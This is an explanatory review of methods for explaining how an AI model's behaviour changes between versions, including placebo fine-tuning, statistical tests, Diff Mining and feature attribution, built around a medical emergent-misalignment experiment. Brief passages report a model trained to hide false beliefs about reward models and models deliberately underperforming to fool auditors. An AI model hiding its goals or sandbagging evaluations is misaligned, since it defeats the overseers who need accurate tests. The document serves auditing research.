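# Explaining what changed between two versions of an AI model: six families of methods and what each can show

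## What it means to explain a change between two model versions

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers keep changing their models after release. They train a model further on new examples, reward it for some answers and penalise others, or add new standing instructions to the start of every conversation. The new version sometimes behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as starting to refuse harmless questions or agree with whatever the user believes. Explaining such a change means finding what differs between the two versions and showing how the update and the difference it made led to the new behaviour.

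Researchers built most of the available tools to examine one model at a time. In February, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position* for applying them systematically to pairs of versions. They sorted the candidate methods into six families: feature attribution, probing, representation similarity, concept discovery, mechanistic interventions and data attribution. The group has since rewritten the paper as *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the six families but defines the task more strictly. Part of the group's motive is legal, as they read the EU's AI Act and comparable rules in US states and China as requiring providers to document what a substantial modification did to a system. In their sample report, they are more careful and leave lawyers to decide whether particular evidence satisfies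 a particular rule.

### Tokens, layers and weights

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and the numbers in it are activations. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then adds one of these tokens to the end of the text, and the calculation starts again.

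The layers compute with weights, numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers and about half a billion weights.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, selected set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common form that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, U and V, so that the layer computes with W + UV. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train a million. A new prompt leaves the weights unchanged but changes the hidden states, because its tokens feed into everything the model computes after them.

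### When a change counts as a behavioural shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues treat a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. They use "checkpoint" for any specified version of the model, not only a saved copy of its weights. An update I is whatever turns one version into the next, so M₁ = I₁(M₀) and M₂ = I₂(M₁). Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's answers) and a new prompt all count as updates.

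A behaviour needs a metric B, a rule that assigns a number to each checkpoint: its accuracy on a set of test questions, for instance, or the share of harmful requests it refuses. The change at step t is

ΔB(M_t) = B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1}),

and a behavioural shift has occurred when the size of this change exceeds a threshold ε, which the investigator sets in advance to suit the metric and the application. The version just before the shift is the reference model and the version just after it is the updated model. Where there are many checkpoints, statistical methods for detecting change points can propose the step at which to look.

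The paper illustrates this with an invented case. M₀ is a general model that people will ask for medical advice. Fine-tuning it on medical facts produces M₁, and adding a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning produces M₂, which has the same weights as M₁. The behaviour of interest is telling users with urgent symptoms to call for help at once. On a set of urgent scenarios, M₀ does this 80 per cent of the time, M₁ 90 per cent and M₂ 20 per cent. With a threshold of 50 points, the 10-point gain from M₀ to M₁ does not count as a shift, but the 70-point fall from M₁ to M₂ does. M₁ therefore becomes the reference model and M₂ the updated model.

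Which changes need explaining depends heavily on the threshold the investigator chooses. With a threshold of 5 points, the improvement from 80 to 90 would need explaining too. The drop to be explained in the paper's main experiment on a real model is about 18 points, so a 50-point threshold would have excluded it.

The metric can also hide changes in individual answers. In one place Ciaperoni and colleagues define B over a set of prompts as the percentage whose answer flips between versions, but they then report ordinary rates, which are a different quantity. When the rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the share of prompts with a changed answer could be anywhere from 10 per cent (ten in a hundred gained, none lost) to 30 per cent (twenty gained, ten lost). In the latter case, an explanation of the net gain may not cover the ten scenarios in which the advice got worse.

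A definition that starts from a metric also misses any change that nobody thought to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind, so a revision can change a model's behaviour without changing any score. They therefore search for differences first, by having a language model read both versions' answers to the same prompts and describe how they differ. Researchers can then design a metric for any difference it finds.

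### Why the updated model alone cannot show what is new

An ordinary explainer takes one model M, and perhaps one prompt x, and returns an explanation of what M does with it, written Φ(M, x). Suppose an investigator applies one to M₂, the version that recommends urgent care only 20 per cent of the time. The method scores each token of a prompt about chest pain by its contribution to the answer, and "mild" and "wait" score high. These words may explain M₂'s bad advice, but they cannot explain the difference between the two versions if they scored as high in M₁, which gave the right advice 90 per cent of the time. To find out, the investigator has to run the method on both versions. In the paper's example, the comparison shows that words that play down symptoms gained importance, while urgency cues such as "chest pain" and "shortness of breath" lost it, a loss that is especially hard to spot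 by examining M₂ alone.

An explanation of the updated model alone cannot show whether the update introduced a feature or the feature was already there. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this problem explanatory underdetermination. A better explainer does not solve it, because the missing information is about the earlier model.

Their main experiment, on a small model they fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gives two examples. In a sample prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but the score for "mild" had risen most since the reference model. The fine-tuned model also used several concepts related to acute symptoms more weakly, and a list of what is active in that model can't show that this is a change. These examples show that the two kinds of analysis can give different answers, but they come from one small model and are too few to show how often this happens.

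The opposite mistake is to credit an update with something old. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that base models already know how to reason, and that thinking models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, learn when to do it. If this is right, someone who examined only the thinking model would find mechanisms for reasoning and wrongly conclude that the latest round of training had created them. Naomi Saphra gave a more general warning in 2023, cited by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. She argued that researchers who analyze only the final checkpoint risk mistaking both the function and the origin of what they find.

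Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that examining the updated model, or asking it to explain itself, addresses why it gives an output rather than what the update altered. They add that a model's account of itself can be fluent without matching the computation behind the answer. This seems right as far as it goes, but it matters less to a developer with a purely practical aim. If disabling a component of the updated model stops the harmful advice, the developer has found a cause and a remedy, and may not care how old the component is. However, the developer still has no reason to think the update was at fault, and so no basis for choosing between withdrawing the update and repairing something that every earlier version shares.

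The case for explaining shifts, rather than only detecting them, currently rests more on what explanations would let developers do than on examples of developers doing it. Explanation might be unnecessary if developers could test each version and withdraw the ones that get worse. One objection is that tests detect a shift only after it has happened and give little guidance on preventing the next one. Barez and colleagues add that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, a difference that will matter only when the inputs change. But their survey also describes the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

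### From comparing explanations to explaining the change

If one explanation is too few, the obvious remedy is two. In February Ciaperoni and colleagues had a comparative explainer do just this: it took a finished explanation of the reference model and a finished explanation of the updated model, and contrasted them. The paper's full title at the time said that explaining behavioural shifts "Requires a Comparative Approach". The new title withdraws half of that. In the revised definition a comparative explainer is a function of both models and of the update itself:

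e_Δ = Φ_Δ(M_pre, M_post, I),

where M_pre is the reference model, M_post the updated model and e_Δ the explanation of the change.

The new formula allows methods whose results can't be reproduced by subtracting one explanation from another. For example, an investigator with both models can copy a hidden state from the reference model into the updated one partway through a calculation and see whether the old behaviour returns, which two separately prepared explanations could not show. The extra argument I also lets an investigator ask whether this particular update caused the difference. Any fine-tuning disturbs a model somewhat, whatever the examples contain, so a list of differences between two versions will mix this general drift with the changes that matter. According to the authors, subtracting explanations does not separate the two. They also set ten criteria that a good comparative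 explanation should meet.

Some methods in use, including some of the paper's own, do not fully meet the definition. When Ciaperoni and colleagues compare word scores in their medical experiment, they compute Φ(M_post, x) − Φ(M_pre, x), which subtracts one finished explanation from another and makes no reference to the update. They use the update elsewhere in their analysis, when they search the fine-tuning data for the responsible examples and when they bring in a placebo model that received a matched round of fine-tuning without the harmful content. They allow for this by distinguishing explainers that use information about the update from explainers that ignore it. The three-part formula therefore describes a whole investigation better than it describes any one tool.

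*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* raises a different objection to differencing. Most comparisons of internals sort representations into those that both versions share and those that only one has, which assumes that the change consists of many small, separate features. The paper suggests that, for reasoning, the change may lie at a higher level. It therefore tries to build the difference by adding interpretable components to the base model and measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers. High recovery suggests that the components capture what the training added. Low recovery shows that the explanation is incomplete, because the fine-tuned model learned something the components cannot represent. A list of differences provides no such test.

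### The six families

The six families of methods differ in what an investigator has to match between the two versions, and therefore in which question the investigator can answer by comparing them.

| Family | What is compared | What comes out | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Importance scores for the same input tokens in each version | A list of tokens that gained or lost weight | Which parts of the input does the updated model rely on more, or less? |
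| Probing | The success of the same kind of small classifier on each version's hidden states | A layer-by-layer profile of how readable a chosen property is | Which information became easier or harder to read from the model? |
| Representation similarity | Both versions' hidden states for a shared set of inputs | A similarity score for each layer | Where in the network do the versions diverge? |
| Concept discovery | Interpretable directions or features in the two versions' activations or weights | A ranking of concepts that grew stronger or weaker | Which concepts changed? |
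| Mechanistic interventions | Behaviour with and without a deliberate change to the hidden states, often a transplant from the other version | The change in behaviour that the alteration causes | Which internal differences matter for the behaviour? |
| Data attribution | Training examples, by their estimated contribution to the changed behaviour | A ranking of examples or training phases | Which training data produced the change? |

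These methods need different levels of access to the model and its training data. Some variants of feature attribution only vary the model's input, so they work on a model behind a commercial interface. Probing, representation similarity and mechanistic interventions need the hidden states of both versions. Data attribution requires the training examples, and Ciaperoni and colleagues warn that assigning credit becomes especially hard after reinforcement learning or several stages of training. They regard mechanistic interventions as the strongest evidence about mechanism, because the investigator changes something and observes the effect. However, these interventions are laborious, and their results can depend on how they are designed.

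### Model diffing and other ways of dividing the ground

This grouping is one research group's proposal, and the group says that it does not mean to prescribe a closed list. Many of the people who do the work would not use its vocabulary. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute what they compute, the usual name for comparing two versions is model diffing, after the "diff" tool with which programmers list the changes between two files. *Diff Mining* (2026) defines it as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change over the course of fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues are more specific about what counts as a difference: a feature or circuit that exists in only one of the models, or one that both share and use differently. (A feature here is a unit of information the model represents, and a circuit a set of connected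 components that together carry out some computation.)

Other researchers use the term more broadly. Kempf and colleagues apply "model diffing" to finding systematic differences in behaviour, whether or not the method examines the models' internals. They found that their improved method, in which a language model compares the two versions' answers, did about as well as one that extracts features from activations. *Diff Mining*, however it defines the term, also works with outputs. It compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to possible next tokens, and the paper argues that these shift in informative ways even on text unrelated to the behaviour that fine-tuning instilled. Neither method fits obviously into one of the six families. Both can help find what changed, but they don't identify which internal difference or training example was responsible.

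The survey by Barez and colleagues covers nearly all the same techniques but classifies them differently. They call an analysis mechanistic if it works on the model's internals, such as hidden states, components or weights, and supports causal claims by intervening on them. Feature attribution in its usual form doesn't qualify, because it identifies the inputs that matter without showing how the model computes with them. Probing qualifies only if someone then alters the hidden states along the direction the probe found and checks whether the output changes. The survey separates representation similarity from model diffing, describing it as an older line of work that mostly tests whether separately trained networks end up alike and seldom identifies the concrete features that a particular update introduced.

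Barez and colleagues divide concept discovery methods between two categories. They put methods that look for concepts a person has named beforehand in a middle category, which is informative about a model's internals but correlational. They class sparse autoencoders, networks that learn their own dictionary of features from a model's activations, as mechanistic, but add that many of these features may play no causal role.

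The sharpest disagreement is over data attribution. Ciaperoni and colleagues count it as one of their six families. Barez and colleagues say it meets neither of their criteria, because many of its methods use gradients (measures of how a small change in the weights would alter the model's error) or text search, and credit a behaviour entirely to the training data while ignoring the computation in between. They still give it a long chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with analysis of a model's internals, using the internals to suggest where a behaviour came from and a search of the training data to check. The two classifications differ because they start from different questions. Researchers can study how a finished model computes its answers without considering its training data, but they need that data to explain why an update changed those answers, since an update made by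 fine-tuning consists mostly of its training examples.

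## Establishing that behaviour changed and that the update caused it

Before applying any of the six families of methods, an investigator has to show that the behaviour changed by more than chance would produce, and that the content of the update, rather than the general drift that comes with any fine-tuning, caused the change. The first step requires a metric, a threshold and a statistical test, and the second requires a placebo model. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

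### Setting up the comparison

The medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues follows all of these steps. Its setting comes from Turner and colleagues, who designed it in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly well outside that data. The reference model is Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the updated model is the same one after LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice that plays down symptoms and discourages timely action. The test set has 150 requests for medical advice, 93 of which describe urgent situations. The metric B is the percentage of answers to those 93 that recommend urgent care, and the threshold is 10 points.

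Both versions have to answer the same prompts using the same decoding method, the rule by which software turns a model's probabilities into text. If the software draws each token at random according to its probability, one model can give two different answers to the same question, so some answers will differ between versions even if the update did nothing. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this source of noise. But it shows only one answer per prompt, so a model that gives dangerous advice in one random draw out of ten may look safe. To find rare answers, an investigator has to sample many times from both versions.

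The choice of metric can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers, not from the models. For example, if a yes-or-no score records only whether a model recommends urgent care, the model could become steadily less insistent over several updates, and the score would not change until the model dropped the recommendation altogether.

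### Testing the change on paired answers

The reference model recommended urgent care in 27 of the 93 urgent scenarios (29.0 per cent), and the updated model did so in 10 (10.8 per cent). To see whether chance could produce such a fall, Ciaperoni and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which compares the two versions scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are much more likely than others to lead any model to recommend urgent care. Pairing the answers controls for this, which is why *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama, prefers the test to unpaired ones.

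Each scenario falls into one of four groups, depending on which versions recommended urgent care. The published rates and p-value fit the counts below, assuming the correction for multiple testing covered two comparisons with the reference model.

| | Updated model recommends urgent care | Updated model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model recommends urgent care | 5 | 22 |
| Reference model does not | 5 | 61 |

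The test discards the 66 scenarios on which the versions agree, because they don't show which version makes the recommendation more often. In the other 27, the updated model dropped the recommendation 22 times and added it 5 times. If the update had made no difference, each of these 27 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 22 or more drops would have been about 0.0008. This probability is called the p-value.

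Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. *C2-Faith* (2026) explains corrections for this to newcomers and uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Ciaperoni and colleagues used Holm's variant, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and the larger ones by smaller factors. Their corrected p-value is 0.0015. Their test was also one-sided, counting only results in the expected direction, which is legitimate if researchers choose the direction before seeing the data. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.003 and leave the conclusion unchanged.

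The exact calculation matters most when few answers differ between the two versions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses it when fewer than 25 pairs of answers differ and uses an approximation otherwise. When a provider publishes only overall scores, the answers cannot be paired, and the library offers unpaired tests for this case.

Ciaperoni and colleagues added a paired bootstrap to estimate the size of the fall, which the p-value does not give. A program draws 93 scenarios at random from the 93, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the difference in rates from both versions' answers to the drawn scenarios. After 10,000 repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the differences. The range of those left is the 95 per cent confidence interval, here −29.0 to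 −8.6 points.

That interval excludes zero but includes falls smaller than the 10-point threshold for a shift. The measured fall was 18.3 points, but the data are also compatible with a true fall of 8.6 points. To be confident that the fall counts as a shift, an investigator would need the whole interval to lie beyond the threshold, which would probably require more scenarios.

Resampling the prompts also does not capture the randomness of training, since a second fine-tuning run on the same data would produce a slightly different model. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) accounts for this by averaging over several training runs within each bootstrap draw. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned three times with different random seeds and found urgent-care rates between 8.6 and 10.8 per cent, so the fall is not the result of a single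 unusual run.

### What keyword scoring can miss

A program checked whether each answer recommended urgent care by searching for phrases from a fixed list. It allowed for negations, so telling someone they do *not* need an ambulance would not count. The search still misses good advice that is worded differently from the list. This may be one reason the reference model scores only 29.0 per cent on scenarios that are all urgent, although a model this small may simply give poor advice.

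Conditional advice is harder for a keyword search to classify correctly. One answer in the fine-tuning data suggests that a user with chest pressure spreading to the jaw wait a few more days, relax, and contact a professional only if the symptoms persist. A model that has learned this pattern may mention emergency care as something for later, and the search could count that as a recommendation, making the updated model look better than it is. The search could also exaggerate the fall in recommendations if fine-tuning made the answers shorter, because shorter answers are less likely to contain any phrase on the list, whatever their quality.

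When a program grades the answers, errors that affect both versions equally distort the comparison less than errors that affect one version more. The simplest check is to have people grade a sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and compare their grades with the program's.

Ciaperoni and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.3, as a second judge to score the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.57 in the reference model to 1.97 in the updated one, which supports the keyword result. But when they tried to repair the updated model by copying in hidden states from the reference model, the judge's score rose to 3.73, higher than the reference model's, while the urgent-care rate recovered only to 22.6 per cent. Someone relying on the judge alone would have reported a complete recovery. The judge was scoring general safety, which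 can improve even when the answer doesn't tell the user to get help now.

### What a placebo model adds

A significant fall after an update does not show which part of the update caused it. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a placebo model on correct medical advice, starting from the same reference model and using identical LoRA settings. The placebo model recommended urgent care in 36.6 per cent of the scenarios, 7.5 points more than the reference model, but the difference is not significant (interval −4.3 to 18.3). Training on medical text alone does not seem to suppress urgent-care advice.

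It would be a mistake to stop there, because one significant change and one non-significant change can come from effects that hardly differ. The updated model has to be compared directly with the placebo. It scored 25.8 points lower, with an interval from −37.6 to −14.0 and a p-value of 0.0001. This is better evidence than the fall from the reference model, since it isolates the quality of the advice and the whole interval lies beyond 10 points. (The placebo is useful again in tests of the models' internals, where the transplant that partly restored the updated model's rate did not raise the placebo's.)

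The 25.8 points may include more than the damage from bad advice, because correct advice may have improved the placebo and the comparison adds any such improvement to the harm. Training the placebo on unrelated text would avoid this, but the two models' training data would then differ in subject as well as in the quality of the advice. An investigator who suspects that the wrong advice did the harm should train the placebo on correct advice, while one who suspects medical fine-tuning of any kind should train it on something else.

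Updates unrelated to a behaviour can still change it. In an experiment on Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be easier to interpret, Ciaperoni and colleagues put ten worked examples of tasks such as debugging code, planning projects and cleaning data in front of 45 medical prompts. The answers then contained an average of 0.49 more cautionary expressions each. Part of this rise may come from the scoring, since the list of expressions included "consult" and "professional", which a businesslike style could produce without any added caution. Either way, an investigator who had used medical examples and seen the same rise would probably have attributed it to their medical content.

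A single placebo gives only one example of what ordinary training does. Ciaperoni and colleagues also suggest checking behaviours that the update should not affect, and measuring how much a metric varies across many pairs of checkpoints. Measurements from many pairs would make the choice of threshold, ε, less arbitrary. With ε at 5 points instead of 10, the placebo's rise of 7.5 points would have counted as a behavioural shift.

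### A placebo that overturned the obvious conclusion

A developer can usually train a placebo, while an outside auditor may depend on the provider to supply one. Once the placebo exists, the comparison can work from text alone. Ciaperoni and colleagues tried this with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, using only the text that each version produced under greedy decoding. The updated model was again trained on bad medical advice, and this time the placebo was trained on creative writing with the same LoRA settings.

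The aim was to find out how the models respond to alarming language. For each of the 93 urgent scenarios, the authors wrote a second version that differed only by the added clause "but it's probably something serious". The effect of the clause is

η = B_clause − B_neutral,

the urgent-care rate with the clause minus the rate without it.

| Model | Urgent-care rate without the clause | 95% interval for the clause's effect (points) |
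|---|---|---|
| Reference | 46.2% | 2.2 to 17.2 |
| Updated (bad medical advice) | 2.2% | −4.3 to 5.4 |
| Placebo (creative writing) | 48.4% | −4.3 to 12.9 |

The clause made the reference model recommend urgent care significantly more often (corrected p = 0.034). It barely affected the updated model, whose rate rose from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent. These results appear to show that training on bad medical advice made the updated model insensitive to signs of danger, which would be a plausible and worrying finding.

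But the placebo, which had been fine-tuned only on creative writing, did not respond significantly to the clause either. The clause's effect on the updated model was 3.2 points smaller than its effect on the placebo, and the interval for that difference, −12.9 to 7.5, includes zero. So the experiment gives no reason to blame the medical content for the lost sensitivity, which fine-tuning of any sort might have caused.

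Ciaperoni and colleagues go further and say that the loss *is not* specific to the medical update, but the figures can't support that claim. The placebo's interval overlaps most of the reference model's, so the placebo may have kept much of its sensitivity, and 93 scenarios are too few to tell. Comparing percentage-point changes is also a problem when one model starts at 2 per cent and the other at 48. The updated model had plenty of room to rise, as the authors note, but a model so strongly inclined against urgent care might need a much harder push before any answer changed. The original conclusion is unsupported but could still be true.

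The same placebo also strengthens the conclusion that the medical data caused the drop in urgent-care advice. Without the clause, the rate of such advice fell from 46.2 to 2.2 per cent after training on bad medical advice, but was 48.4 per cent after training on creative writing. The medical data may not have caused the change in sensitivity to wording.

### When nobody knows which behaviour changed

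So far the investigator has had a behaviour in mind. An investigator who doesn't can have a language model compare the two versions' answers, as Kempf and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. But a rare behaviour may not appear in any of those answers. Diff Mining, a method Greg Kocher and three colleagues published in August, looks for traces of it in the scores a model assigns to every possible next token, including tokens it almost never chooses.

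These scores are called logits, and the software converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a piece of text x, the method computes

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x),

the fine-tuned model's logit minus the base model's. Both models read the same ordinary web text. The recommended settings use 1,000 samples and the first 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 contexts.

One test model in *Diff Mining* had learned false facts about baking, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. Compared with its base model, it gave "cake" a higher logit in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, with an average increase of 2.94. The logit for the less relevant token "Applied" rose in 20,179 contexts, with an average increase of 0.67.

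The paper describes two ways of turning millions of such differences into something a person can read. Top-K aggregation takes the K tokens whose logits rose most in each context, with K = 100 as the usual setting, and counts how often each token makes the list:

s(v) = the number of contexts in which v is among the K largest increases.

The result is a single list of the tokens with the highest counts. This is easy to compute, but if a model was fine-tuned on two subjects, the list will mix tokens from both.

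The alternative uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. The investigator builds a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeps the largest increases in each row, and sets everything else to zero. The algorithm then approximates M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries (M ≈ WH). Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. The authors tried this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and programming comments, asking for five topics. One contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms but also "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which the authors trace to the headings in the training documents.

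To evaluate Top-K, the researchers asked a language model what fraction of the listed tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also gave the list to a GPT-5 agent that could question both models, and had another model grade the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. They compared Top-K with Activation Difference Lens, which derives its tokens from average differences in hidden states. To make the task harder, they mixed the baking documents used for fine-tuning with up to twice as much general text. Top-K did better on both measures at every mixture. The comparison used one subject and versions of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the researchers acknowledge that their evaluation is limited.

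A harder case was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) Top-K found tokens related to about a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate even where it makes no sense. The tokens Top-K found depended on the text used. Colour words appeared with a multilingual collection and matched a belief about answers in Spanish, while "odds" appeared with a set of mathematics problems and matched a belief about probabilities.

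This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the authors could compare the tokens with a list of the right answers. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would not learn that the belief concerned recipes, and the same list of tokens contained "for", "XYZ" and several numerals. The token lists can also mislead. When the authors mixed general text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic tokens often rose, perhaps because further training on ordinary web text undid some earlier suppression. An auditor might reasonably suspect that someone had trained the model on pornography. A placebo model trained only on the general text would help to test this.

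Top-K also counts only increases. If an update makes a model stop recommending urgent care, the method can detect this only through what the model becomes more likely to write instead. The investigator also needs both models' token scores, ideally for many tokens at each position, which commercial services often do not provide. *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead groups similar passages and looks for groups where one model predicts the text better than the other. It finds differences in formatting or specialist vocabulary that do not show up in an average score.

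Any pattern the search finds is only a candidate until the investigator tests it on fresh prompts, because the most striking of hundreds of patterns will look weaker on new data. These tests also need a correction for multiple testing, since an investigator who tests 50 candidates at the usual 5 per cent level should expect two or three to pass even if nothing has changed.

### Whether evaluation makes explanation unnecessary

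If evaluation can do all this, a developer might not need explanations at all. The medical case makes this objection look strong. Ordinary testing revealed the fall, and a model trained on correct advice as a placebo showed no fall, which identified the bad advice as the cause and correct advice as a remedy. A developer could replace the data and release the resulting model without learning which layers or concepts had changed.

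Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that tests detect a shift only after it has happened, that evaluation cannot guide a targeted repair, and that a model can pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. Their own experiments do not predict any shift in advance either. Their point about repair has more evidence behind it. They made the updated model's advice safer by altering its hidden states without retraining, though it is not yet clear whether this works better than retraining on good data.

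A more persuasive argument for explanation is that placebos can require many training runs. The medical update had one suspected ingredient, so one extra model was enough. A commercial update may combine many datasets with several rounds of reinforcement learning. Leaving out each of ten ingredients one at a time would take ten more training runs, and testing every combination would take 1,024. An explanation that narrowed the ten ingredients to two would avoid most of those runs, even if it were only a correlation, because the developer could then check it with placebos.

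Evaluation is also weak against a model that behaves differently under test. In a 2025 exercise that *Diff Mining* cites, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. This shows how hard it is to detect deliberate underperformance, though not that explaining the models' internals would have solved the problem. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their method, which compares the internal features of different models, as a first step towards finding behaviours that nobody thought to test for. They say that rigorous validation must follow and that the method complements behavioural evaluation.

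## Feature attribution: which parts of the input gained or lost weight

Once tests have shown that an update changed a model's answers, an investigator may want to know which parts of the prompt now matter more or less. Feature attribution gives each part of an input, usually a token, a score for its contribution to the model's output. Delta attribution is the difference between the two versions' scores for the same token:

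Δφᵢ(x) = φᵢ(M_post, x) − φᵢ(M_pre, x).

To compute the change in attribution, the investigator chooses a prompt, a target (the output to explain), a baseline (an input that stands for "no information") and a scoring method, then scores every token in both versions and subtracts one set of scores from the other. All four choices have to be the same for both versions, because otherwise the difference may come from the choices and not from the update.

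### Three ways to score a token

Occlusion is the simplest method. Let f(x) be a single number that the model computes for prompt x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. A token's occlusion score is f(x) minus the value of f when that token is replaced with a neutral one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the padding token, a filler that software adds to make texts equal in length. Occlusion takes one extra run per token and needs only the model's token probabilities, but it can miss tokens that duplicate each other. If a prompt mentions both "crushing chest pain" and "heart attack", replacing either one may barely change f, so both would score low.

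SHAP deals with this by trying many combinations of features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Starting from the baseline, the method adds the input's features one at a time in a random order and records how much f changes with each addition. A feature's score is the average change it produces over all possible orders. Exact calculation is rarely feasible beyond about 20 features because d features have 2ᵈ subsets, so software uses a sample of them.

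Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, relies on gradients, which measure how fast f changes when an input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model, the xᵢ are the entries of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. A token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. Points in the middle of the path don't correspond to actual text, so the scores depend partly on how the model handles inputs it never receives in use.

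These methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A change in attribution found with one method is therefore worth checking with another.

### What delta attributions add up to

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness: the scores for an input add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

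Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Writing this out for both versions and subtracting gives

Σᵢ Δφᵢ = [f_post(x) − f_post(x′)] − [f_pre(x) − f_pre(x′)]
= [f_post(x) − f_pre(x)] − [f_post(x′) − f_pre(x′)].

So the delta attributions add up to the change in output at the input minus the change in output at the baseline.

Attribution scores can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the reference model computes f_pre = 2x₁ + x₂, the updated model computes f_post = x₁ + 3x₂, and the input is (1, 1). Because both models are weighted sums, a feature's score in each is its weight times its distance from the baseline.

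| Baseline | Scores in reference model | Scores in updated model | Delta attributions | Output change at input | Output change at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The update halved the weight on x₁. With the baseline (0, 0), x₁'s score falls by one point, but with (1, 0) x₁ appears unchanged, because a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero. Both results are correct, since the first compares the input with nothing and the second compares it with a case that already has x₁. In a medical prompt, the corresponding choice is whether to compare a message with a blank or with the same message without its mention of chest pain.

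Most of a change in output can also occur at the baseline, where token attributions don't capture it. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of a complacent answer from −60 to −40 on a real prompt, and from −90 to −72 on the blank baseline. The attributions to the prompt's tokens then change by a total of only 2, the difference between the rise of 20 on the prompt and the rise of 18 on the baseline. A ranking of tokens would not show that the update has made the model more complacent whatever the user writes. Reports of delta attributions should therefore include the change at the baseline.

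Rescaling the scores creates a different problem, because a feature can seem to lose importance when its contribution hasn't changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores, because the size of Integrated Gradients scores depends on the scale of the embeddings. This is reasonable within one model, but if two features' scores go from 2 and 1 in one version to 4 and 1 in the next, the second feature's share falls from 33 to 20 per cent even though its score is the same.

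Integrated Gradients is linear, so the scores for the difference between two functions equal the difference between their scores. Subtracting the two versions' scores without rescaling therefore gives the same result as explaining the single function f_post − f_pre, provided the update left the embeddings unchanged, as LoRA usually does. This weakens the objection that two separate explanations can't explain a change, at least for changes in output. The other half of the objection still applies, because the result makes no use of the update and can't separate its effect from general drift.

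### Whose answer the scores explain

The choice of target can reverse the meaning of a result. In the February version of their medical experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues used the total log-likelihood of the reference model's response as the target. In the revision, they refer only to the generated response tokens and don't specify which model generated them.

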